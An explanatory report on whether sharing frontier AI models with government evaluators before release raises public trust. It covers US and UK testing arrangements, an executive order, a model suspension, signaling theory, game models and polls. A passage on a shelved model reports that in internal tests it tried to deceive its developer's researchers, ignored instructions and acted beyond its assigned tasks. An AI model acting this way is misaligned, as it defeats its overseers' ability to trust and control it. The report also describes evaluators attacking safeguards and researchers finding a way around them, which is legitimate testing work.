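# Does sharing AI systems with governments before release raise public trust and perceived safety?

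## What early government access is, and what "public trust" means here

Early government access means that an AI developer lets a government body examine a model before the public can use it. The practice grew out of promises that companies made in 2023. Five large developers now have such agreements with the US government: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A small unit of the Commerce Department does most of the US testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

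Officials have linked the practice with trust from the start. In August 2024, the unit's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the first American agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which presented them as helping "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all". Whether the practice makes the public trust AI more is a separate question. Answering it requires specifying what happens when a developer shares a model, and whom or what people would then be trusting.

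### What changes hands

The developer gives evaluators a working model, which often differs from the version customers will get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards include training that makes a model decline dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful answers. Developers weaken or remove them because, if a model refuses to discuss an attack on a power grid, evaluators learn little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusal.

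Evaluators can also try to break the safeguards. Testing the stripped model measures how dangerous it is without safeguards, while attacking the safeguards measures how well they contain that danger in the product people will use. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government partners early access for both kinds of testing, for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

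The tests cover a narrower range of risks than the word "safety" suggests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A person who wonders whether a chatbot is safe may instead be thinking of wrong medical advice, leaks of personal data or harm to a child. A clean result on bioweapons doesn't show that a chatbot is safe in any of these ways. In 2024 the institute referred more broadly to "safety risks" and "a range of risk areas", but by May 2026 the stated subject was national security.

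It is less settled how long evaluators have to test a model. NIST's announcements of the agreements mention no minimum period. The one official figure comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access for "up to 30 days". This is a maximum, so two days of access would also fall within it. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later, so the common shorthand "30 days before release" is slightly inaccurate. The figure was a compromise. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days and that the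 companies preferred 14.

The findings go to the developer and to other officials. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. By 2026 evaluators from across the government could take part and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing could take place in classified settings. Under the executive order, officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". None of these terms gives the public a right to the results, and the White House has not published even the framework for the newest reviews.

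### From promises to Executive Order 14409

The earliest promises were loose. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that July and eight more followed in September. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists internal and external testing before release among these commitments. External testers can be private contractors, so the American commitments did not clearly promise that the government would test the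 models.

The August 2024 agreements filled that gap for two companies. Under each memorandum of understanding (MOU), the US AI Safety Institute would receive major new models from OpenAI or Anthropic before and after public release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the older partnerships as "ongoing" and said they reflected "updated MOUs".

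Executive Order 14409 followed four weeks later and opened a second route, run by different people. It applies to "covered frontier models", which are identified through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. As the order is worded, a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill at hacking would not be covered. The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the tests and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, hand it over, and help the government choose the trusted partners who would get it next. Sharing the model with these partners serves a purpose besides safety testing, because it gives those who defend banks, hospitals and utilities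 a head start against attacks that the model might make easier.

Officials went over the finished framework with selected companies at the White House on August 4. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from reporting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models (whose developers do not release the weights for download) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that neither phrase was clearly defined. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch, rather than an early checkpoint. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's staff would have limited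 use of them during the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that two months later the public still had no definition of a covered frontier model.

On September 29, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of it voluntary. In early December the administration gave the signatories until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor paid by the company is a different kind of evaluator from a government institute, whose role the accord does not expand. CAISSI continues to work on methods. As of December, NIST was taking public comment on its draft guidance for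 measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user.

In Britain, access is voluntary, so companies can refuse it, and it has become less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month.

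### Testing bodies and the power to stop a release

CAISSI and UK AISI are not regulators in the strict sense. A regulator writes binding rules, checks whether companies follow them and penalizes those that do not. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts CAISSI with the US highway safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. CAISSI has voluntary agreements, guidelines and evaluations. Its mandate does not let it hold back a model, and section 3(c) of the executive order bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. UK AISI, a research organization inside the British government's technology department, has no statutory power over releases either.

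The US government nevertheless took a model off the market in June 2026 by another legal route, export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

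The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models from several companies could do the same things, but it also trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

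It matters for trust that the government intervened three days after launch, despite weeks of earlier testing with the company, and that it used national security powers that exist independently of the testing agreements. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

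People disagree about whether this arrangement is voluntary in practice and whether it gives the government too much power or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. His claim has some merit, because a developer that has watched a competitor's product disappear within three days has a strong reason to cooperate, whatever section 3(c) provides. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called voluntary frameworks insufficient in remarks carried by CGTN (2026) and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems. Anthropic also favors a power to block, provided that it comes through a transparent and technically grounded statutory process. The companies' immediate complaint is unpredictability,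 and Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) described both Anthropic and OpenAI as pressing for a codified process in place of case-by-case decisions.

China and the European Union both base their approach on legal duties. Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The authorities can order a provider to suspend a service for serious breaches. Providers must also show that they meet a political requirement, because Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A completed filing is therefore partly evidence of political compliance, which is different from a low risk of cyberattack.

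The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves most of the testing to the developer. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Providers do not have to submit each model for approval before launch. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine those that do not comply. The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, lack these formal powers, though they may see a particular model earlier and in more detail.

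### What people would be trusting

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting. Surveys tend to miss this vulnerability. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice on medication is vulnerable to it in a way that someone who only has a good opinion of AI is not.

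*Trustworthiness* is whether the system or organization deserves that expectation. It can change without people's trust changing, and vice versa. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with trustworthiness. If early access raises trust, that is an improvement only if people trusted too little before. If they trusted too much, a sound evaluation that reached them should make them warier. *Perceived safety* is a belief about how safe a system is, whatever its real risk. It usually contributes to trust, but someone may think a chatbot harmless and still refuse to tell it anything private because they dislike the company that keeps the records.

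Public trust can also mean trust in any of four things. People may trust the AI system to behave well when they use it. They may trust its developer to be honest and careful, including about products that do not exist yet. They may trust the evaluator to be competent and independent, and reports of informal White House oversight of CAISSI are relevant to that trust. Or they may trust the overall system of rules, incentives, testers and emergency powers that is supposed to catch a dangerous model, whoever built it.

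The suspension of Fable 5 shows how these kinds of trust can change independently. A newspaper reader who learned in June 2026 that the government had pulled a model it had helped to test might reasonably have trusted the model less. She might have trusted Anthropic less because its safeguards had a gap, or more because it complied at once and published its side of the story. She might have thought less of the evaluators, who had weeks with the model and did not prevent the problem. She might also have gained confidence in the arrangement because somebody could switch a model off, or lost confidence because the process was so improvised. A poll that asked her only whether she now trusted AI more or less would have combined all of these reactions into one answer.

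### The chain from access to use

For early access to raise trust in the way its supporters suggest, several things have to happen in order:

1. A developer gives an evaluator access to a model before release.
2. Members of the public hear about it.
3. They infer something about how safe the system is.
4. Their trust in the system changes.
5. They use it differently, whether more, less or for other tasks.

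Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A developer can decline to share its system, as UK AISI has reportedly found. If it does share, people may hear only that testing occurred, not what it found. NIST's announcement of more than 40 evaluations did not include their findings. Hearing about the testing can also make people trust the system less. Learning that government specialists want to check a product for help with chemical weapons may reassure one person and alarm another who had not known this was a concern.

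The early steps also limit the size of any effect. Suppose that news of a test raises trust by ten points on a 100-point scale among those who hear it, and that one adult in ten hears it. Average trust across all adults then rises by one point. An experiment that shows everyone the news would measure the ten-point rise but not who would hear the news outside the experiment.

Whether people use an AI system depends on more than whether they trust it. People use systems they distrust because an employer requires it or because nothing else is as convenient, and they ignore systems they trust but do not need. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of either trust or distrust.

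Testing could also affect trust without any publicity. If evaluators find a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, fewer things go wrong, and users may come to trust the system through experience without ever having heard of CAISI. This benefit of early access would depend on what evaluators find and what developers do about it, and it could occur even if announcing a test changed no one's opinion.

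## What sharing a model can tell the public about its developer

People outside an AI company can't watch it work. They see a product, a launch announcement and perhaps a statement that a government body examined the model first. Signaling theory can help explain whether that statement should change their opinion of the developer. This branch of economics studies how someone with private information can convince others who know that the person would gain by bluffing.

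The classic example is education. The economist Michael Spence, who formalized the theory in 1973, assumed that a degree adds nothing to a worker's productivity. Employers can still use it to judge ability if studying is harder for less able workers, because fewer of them will finish. But if studying were equally hard for everyone, however hard it was, able and less able workers would have the same reason to get a degree, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

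The same logic applies to early government access. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 units of profit to any developer, and sharing a model costs a careful developer 2. If sharing would cost a careless developer 12, because evaluators would find embarrassing faults that delay the launch, only careful developers share and the public can tell them apart. If it would cost a careless developer only 4, both kinds share, and the public cannot tell from sharing which developers are careful.

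The value of a reputation for care matters as well as the cost of sharing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that spending money up front would not convince anyone, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being believed and will spend the same amount. A careless developer may likewise gain more from a reputation for care, because it has more scrutiny to avoid. If that reputation is worth 15 to it, it will share even at a cost of 12.

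Sharing a model is harder on a careless developer than on a careful one only if evaluators find the model's faults and somebody acts on them. Every developer that shares has to prepare a model, often with reduced safeguards, and spare staff to answer questions. Under the American arrangements, the public may not hear of a bad result, and CAISI can't block a launch over one. The government can still use export controls, as it did against Fable 5, but a developer can't escape those by refusing to share. For a careless developer, sharing mainly adds the risk that officials learn of a weakness sooner.

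Sharing also has benefits besides reputation. The developer gets expert testing without hiring the testers, and advice on what to improve. If these benefits outweigh the trouble of sharing, a developer would share even if nobody gave it credit, and the public could then learn little from the decision about how careful the developer is.

### Four kinds of cost

Signals differ in when they burden the sender and in whether that burden depends on what the sender does afterward. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) uses these two distinctions to sort signals between states into four kinds. *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these four kinds to AI. The right-hand column below gives examples of each for early access.

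| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to share every major model |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Staff time spent preparing a model for evaluators |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Support for evaluators at each new release |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Early spending on safeguards that makes later tests easier to pass |

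CSET classes public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as "tied hands" signals, so a promise of early access fits that category. Such a promise is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. In Britain, where OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly withheld new models from the government despite the promises of 2023, the only penalty for refusing access is bad publicity, and its severity depends on how many customers hear of the refusal and care about it.

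A promise to share also becomes less informative over time. Patell and Guest point out that the theory usually treats the sender's character as fixed, whereas real decision-makers leave and those who stay change their aims. They were writing about governments, but the same problem applies to companies. A developer that agreed to share in 2024 may have new managers and a closer competitor by 2026, so the agreement is weak evidence of what it will do then.

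Sunk costs are a poor guide to a developer's character if they are the same for every developer, and the staff time needed to prepare a model is roughly the same for all. They are also likely to be small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Installment costs seem to be a better guide, because a developer that supports evaluators release after release keeps paying. But Quek explains that observers may discount future costs and may doubt that the sender will keep paying them.

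Reducible costs come closest to making careless developers pay more than careful ones. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards before the evaluation recovers some of that money if the tests go smoothly and the launch stays on schedule. This works only if a bad test would have delayed the launch. A more explicit version would resemble the escrow that Patell and Guest discuss for states, in which a government deposits assets and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. An AI developer could similarly deposit money and get it back only if evaluators found the model to be as safe as the developer had said.

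Quek tested how ordinary people interpret the four kinds. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults considered a country that threatens war over a disputed territory. They were told that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The drop from 3.42 to 2.99 was not statistically significant, but a cost of 2 clearly did not make the threat more credible. Tied hands and installment costs produced the same pattern. Reducible costs were the only kind for which a cost of 2 made the threat more credible, with average ratings of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95 at the three cost levels.

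If the public judges companies as participants judged these imaginary countries, sharing a model at little expense would be no more convincing than a press release about safety. That assumption is very uncertain, because the scenarios concerned war and Quek told participants exactly what each signal cost. The public has no such figure for early access, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

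### What sharing reveals as it becomes common

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how quickly the signal fades. Take 200 imaginary developers, of which 100 are careful and 100 careless. Someone who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that it is careful at 50%. Now let 95 of the careful developers share their models, along with 40 of the careless ones. Of the 135 that share, 95 are careful, so the chance rises to about 70%:

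P(careful | shares) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

If 90 of the careless developers share, there are 185 sharers, and the chance that any one of them is careful is only about 51%. The careful developers behave the same way in both cases, but their sharing is weaker evidence of care here because more of the careless developers share too.

| Careless developers that share | Chance that a sharer is careful | Chance that a refuser is careful |
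|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

The starting figures are invented, and few people would do this arithmetic on hearing the news. But the belief would change in the same direction from any starting point short of certainty. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of sharing, which is 95 to 40 in the first case and 95 to 90 in the second.

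The example also shows that signaling can't raise a well-reasoning public's average trust in developers. Suppose 40 careless developers share their models. The public's estimate of the chance that a developer is careful rises to 70% for the 135 that share and falls to 8% for the 65 that don't. The average across all 200 is still 50% because no developer has become more careful. Sharing moves trust from some developers to others, which helps customers choose between them, but raising trust in AI generally would require something else.

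US practice is already near the bottom of the table. Five large developers have agreements with the US government, so having one barely distinguishes any of them from the other four. It could still distinguish them from developers that have none, but that inference is weak because officials briefed only selected companies on this year's framework, and a small laboratory may lack an agreement because it wasn't invited.

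Once every large developer shares its models, the public can learn something new about a developer only from a refusal. If nobody was expected to refuse, Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to interpret a refusal, so people have to guess at the reason. They might suspect that the developer has something to hide, or they might accept a more ordinary explanation, such as a dispute over security or a decision to work with one government's testers rather than another's. Anthropic reportedly held models back from UK AISI in the same year that it worked closely with CAISI, which makes a general fear of testing an unlikely explanation.

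Even if all developers share their models, they could still differ in what they share and for how long. One might give a government a month of access to a model with its safeguards removed, and another might give two days of access to a finished product. If the public could see these differences, it might learn things about each developer that it can no longer learn from the fact of sharing alone.

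### Finding faults

Early access can also earn trust because evaluators find faults that developers then fix, even if the public learns nothing about the developer's character. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a serious fault, evaluators find five of these faults, and developers fix four of the five. Six faulty models then reach the public instead of ten. The benefit to each model is the same whether one developer shares or all of them do.

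Each careless developer that shares its models makes sharing a weaker sign of care. But those models presumably have more faults to find, so evaluators can improve them most. If a government persuaded every company to share, sharing would no longer indicate care, but testing would bring the greatest benefit. The claim that early access identifies responsible companies requires evidence that irresponsible ones stay away, whereas showing that it makes products safer depends on what evaluators found and what developers changed.

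Fault-finding can also fail. Evaluators can only find the problems they look for, and the American tests cover a narrow range of risks. They can also search hard and still miss something, as they did with Fable 5's safeguards. Developers might do less testing of their own if they expect a government laboratory to catch their mistakes. Even if testing makes a product safer, trust may not rise, because users can't see the accidents it prevented.

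### Costlier decisions in 2026

A company can share a model with a government and still sell it, but it can't sell a model it withholds. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used an early case of withholding in *Decoding Intentions* for this reason. They contrasted OpenAI's publication of a system card (a document on a model's risks and testing) for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. They treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and as more convincing evidence of its intentions than a system card would be.

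OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

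A decision like this can be strong evidence even if few developers ever make it. Suppose 10% of careful developers and 1% of careless ones would at some point shelve a finished model for safety reasons. If a developer is initially as likely to be careful as careless, seeing it shelve a model raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to 91%, a much larger increase than sharing produced in the earlier example.

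A careless company might also have shelved this model, because software that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission is a bad product, and business customers would have complained. If 5% of careless developers would have done the same for commercial reasons, the chance falls to 67%. The loss was also temporary, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. People who read the news learned that OpenAI had been willing to cancel a launch, but also that it had built a model that tried to deceive the company's researchers, so they could reasonably trust the company more but its technology less.

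Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview are similarly hard to interpret. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model that it did not intend to release to the public. It judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced and offered the model to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it also got good advertising by announcing that the model was its most capable yet.

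Delaying the training of a model is harder to explain as ordinary business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race among a few companies, and a careless competitor would have little reason to make it. But outsiders can't easily check the delay, because they don't know when the training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay.

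A decision's value as a signal can also differ from its practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if that is right, the delay can still be informative about Anthropic because of what the company gave up. Early access can require a developer to give up little, yet have a large benefit if evaluators catch something serious.

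### Why users' trust has to depend on the regulator

The discussion so far has treated the evaluator's behaviour as fixed. But testing takes money and effort, and evaluators may test less thoroughly than they should. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a game in which users, developers and regulators all respond to incentives. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, which in this game means using it. Developers build either a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Regulators decide whether to pay to enforce the rules.

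The table shows the payoffs when the user trusts. The values come from the paper's simulations, and the harm from an unsafe system is set equal to the benefit from a safe one. Use of the system is worth 4 to each player. Making the system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer fines it 1.5, which lowers the regulator's payoff by another 0.5.

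| Developer builds | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe system | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe system | Enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe system | Does not enforce | −4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, and those who spent money on safety or enforcement lose it.

Whether the user should trust a system enough to use it depends on *y*, the share of systems that are safe. If a safe system is worth 1 and an unsafe one −1, using a system is worth *y* − (1 − *y*) on average, which is positive only when *y* is above one half. More generally, if an unsafe system is worth a negative amount ε, the threshold is ε / (ε − 1). The threshold rises to three quarters if an unsafe system does three times as much harm as a safe one does good, and to nine tenths if it does nine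 times as much. If even an unsafe system leaves the user better off than no system, she should use it regardless of *y*.

In the model, safety costs developers 0.5 and spares them a fine of 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator is above one third. Regulators always do better by not enforcing, because enforcement costs them money and they earn 4 whenever people use AI, whether or not they have enforced anything. A heavier fine doesn't help, because regulators still wouldn't impose it. Each player gradually copies others of its kind who are doing better, so where unsafe systems are harmful, regulators stop enforcing, developers stop building safe systems and users stay away from AI.

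Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch improves enforcement only while there are unsafe developers to catch. When developers build safe systems, regulators stop earning rewards and enforce the rules less, so unsafe systems return. In some of the simulations, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and trust a system only if its regulator has a good one. A lax regulator now loses both its users and its income. When all users do this and developers build safe systems, a regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by being lax, so it keeps enforcing. Users have to make their trust depend on how well regulators work, because a lax regulator would still earn an income if people trusted any system that had a regulator.

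If enforcement costs 5 and use of AI brings in only 4, the regulator loses money by enforcing, and conditional trust can't fix that. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, since evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with developers for the same experts. They recommend public investment in governments' ability to assess models, and a register of models so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system.

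Early government access lacks two of the conditions for the good outcome in this game. The first is a penalty, without which developers in the game never pay for safety. CAISI and UK AISI can't impose fines, and lost sales after a bad report could serve as a penalty only if the report were public. The second is that users know how good the evaluators are, and they can't learn that from an announcement that testing took place. The game also fits poorly because its regulator earns more with every new user, which makes it more like a hired auditor than a unit inside a government department. Government evaluators may therefore have less reason to be lax than the game implies, but they may have other motives that it leaves out, such as pressure from above.

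### Users who check, and players made of software

In the 2024 game, trust is a single decision to use a product. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking on a developer less often, which is closer to the everyday meaning. In its model, users deal with the same developer many times and can make the effort to check on it, for example by verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how regulators audited the system.

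Some of these users always adopt the technology and never check. Others check every time and leave when they find something unsafe. A third group checks until it has seen a run of safe behavior and only occasionally after that. If the run lasts three rounds out of ten and these users then check one time in ten, they do on average 37% as much checking as users who check every time. An unsafe developer can exploit the first group in every round, but the other two groups check at the start and leave after one round.

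The simulations settled into three long-run states. In one, developers build unsafe systems and nobody uses them. In another, the systems are unsafe but widely used. In the third, the good outcome, the systems are safe and widely used. This requires that the penalty for unsafe systems exceed the extra cost of safety, and that occasional checking remain easy enough for users. Too much trust is therefore dangerous, because it removes a reason for developers to build safe systems. On this view, early access would help most if evaluators made checking easier by publishing findings that a user can read in a minute. A vague statement that a model has been tested might do harm if it persuaded people to stop checking.

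Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the equations with AI agents. They gave the payoffs of the three-player game to OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in separate runs, to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and had each model play all three roles. In single-round games, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o agents trust and comply more. With the Mistral agents, users withdrew their trust and developers and regulators stopped complying, even when enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's dipped and then recovered.

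The result reverses with the choice of language model, so it is weak evidence about people. Both models are also several generations old, and neither has anything at stake when a system turns out to be unsafe. The experiment is more useful as a warning that conditional trust, which looks reliable in the equations, may depend on how the players interpret a regulator's reputation.

All of these models leave out much that matters to real trust. Users in the 2024 game can't choose between rival products, and the game does not fully capture the race between AI companies, as its authors acknowledge. The payoffs are assumed, not measured. Such a model can show that trust collapses if regulators gain nothing from doing their job well, or that a remedy fails above a certain cost, but not whether a given announcement about CAISSI would raise anybody's trust, or by how much.

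### Hidden quality and visible badges

An experiment with real people addresses that question more directly. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, recruited 330 participants online and asked each to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Participants earned a small payment for each correct answer.

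Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was an imperfect badge because every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a system with a high score had an 87.5% chance of being good when three of the ten were bad, 67% when six were bad, and 25% when nine were bad.

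In the middle case, the badge should change what a sensible person does. A system picked at random would give the right answer 45% of the time, which is worse than deciding alone, while one with a high score would be right 65% of the time.

Participants who saw only names used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over 30 rounds. Those who saw the scores avoided bad systems at high rates and earned more, except when nine in ten were bad. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. People used AI about as often with the scores as without them, but they chose better systems when they did.

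Another 30 people faced systems of which nine in ten were bad. They saw all the information about each system, including the quality of the data behind it, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They avoided the bad systems, but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to the good one, which was right 90% of the time, and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. The researchers suggest risk aversion as one possible reason.

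A note saying "tested by the government" goes on every system that evaluators have examined, whatever they found. If every developer shares its systems, good and bad ones all carry the note, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that a system is good. This makes early access more comparable to the badge that a third of bad systems carried than to the accuracy score, which helped because most bad systems could not score highly.

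Participants in the experiment had an easier task than users in the real market. Prices were fixed, no company advertised, and participants found out after every decision whether the answer had been right. Users get almost no such feedback on the risks that government evaluators test for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and tax advice can't learn, even from years of satisfactory answers, whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

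## What polls show: support for testing is not the same as trust in tested systems

Polls show that most Americans support testing advanced AI models before release, and a developer that shares its models with the government can cite these polls. But they don't measure whether people trust a model more after learning that it passed a test.

### Four polls from May and June 2026

On May 7, two days after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety. Over the next three days, Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports 71%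 support for mandatory testing, but the survey left out Democrats and independents, so this figure doesn't describe the public as a whole.

Two polls followed in June, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while Fable 5 was off the market.

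| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, May 7 | 1,000 Americans | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% support, 4% oppose, 14% neutral |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Preferred approach to oversight of advanced AI | 71% "Independent security testing should be required by law"; 17% voluntary testing by companies; 12% no testing standards |
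| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | 59% support, 23% oppose, 18% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | The same voters | Preferred approach to reviewing advanced models | 65% required review, 22% voluntary review, 14% not sure |
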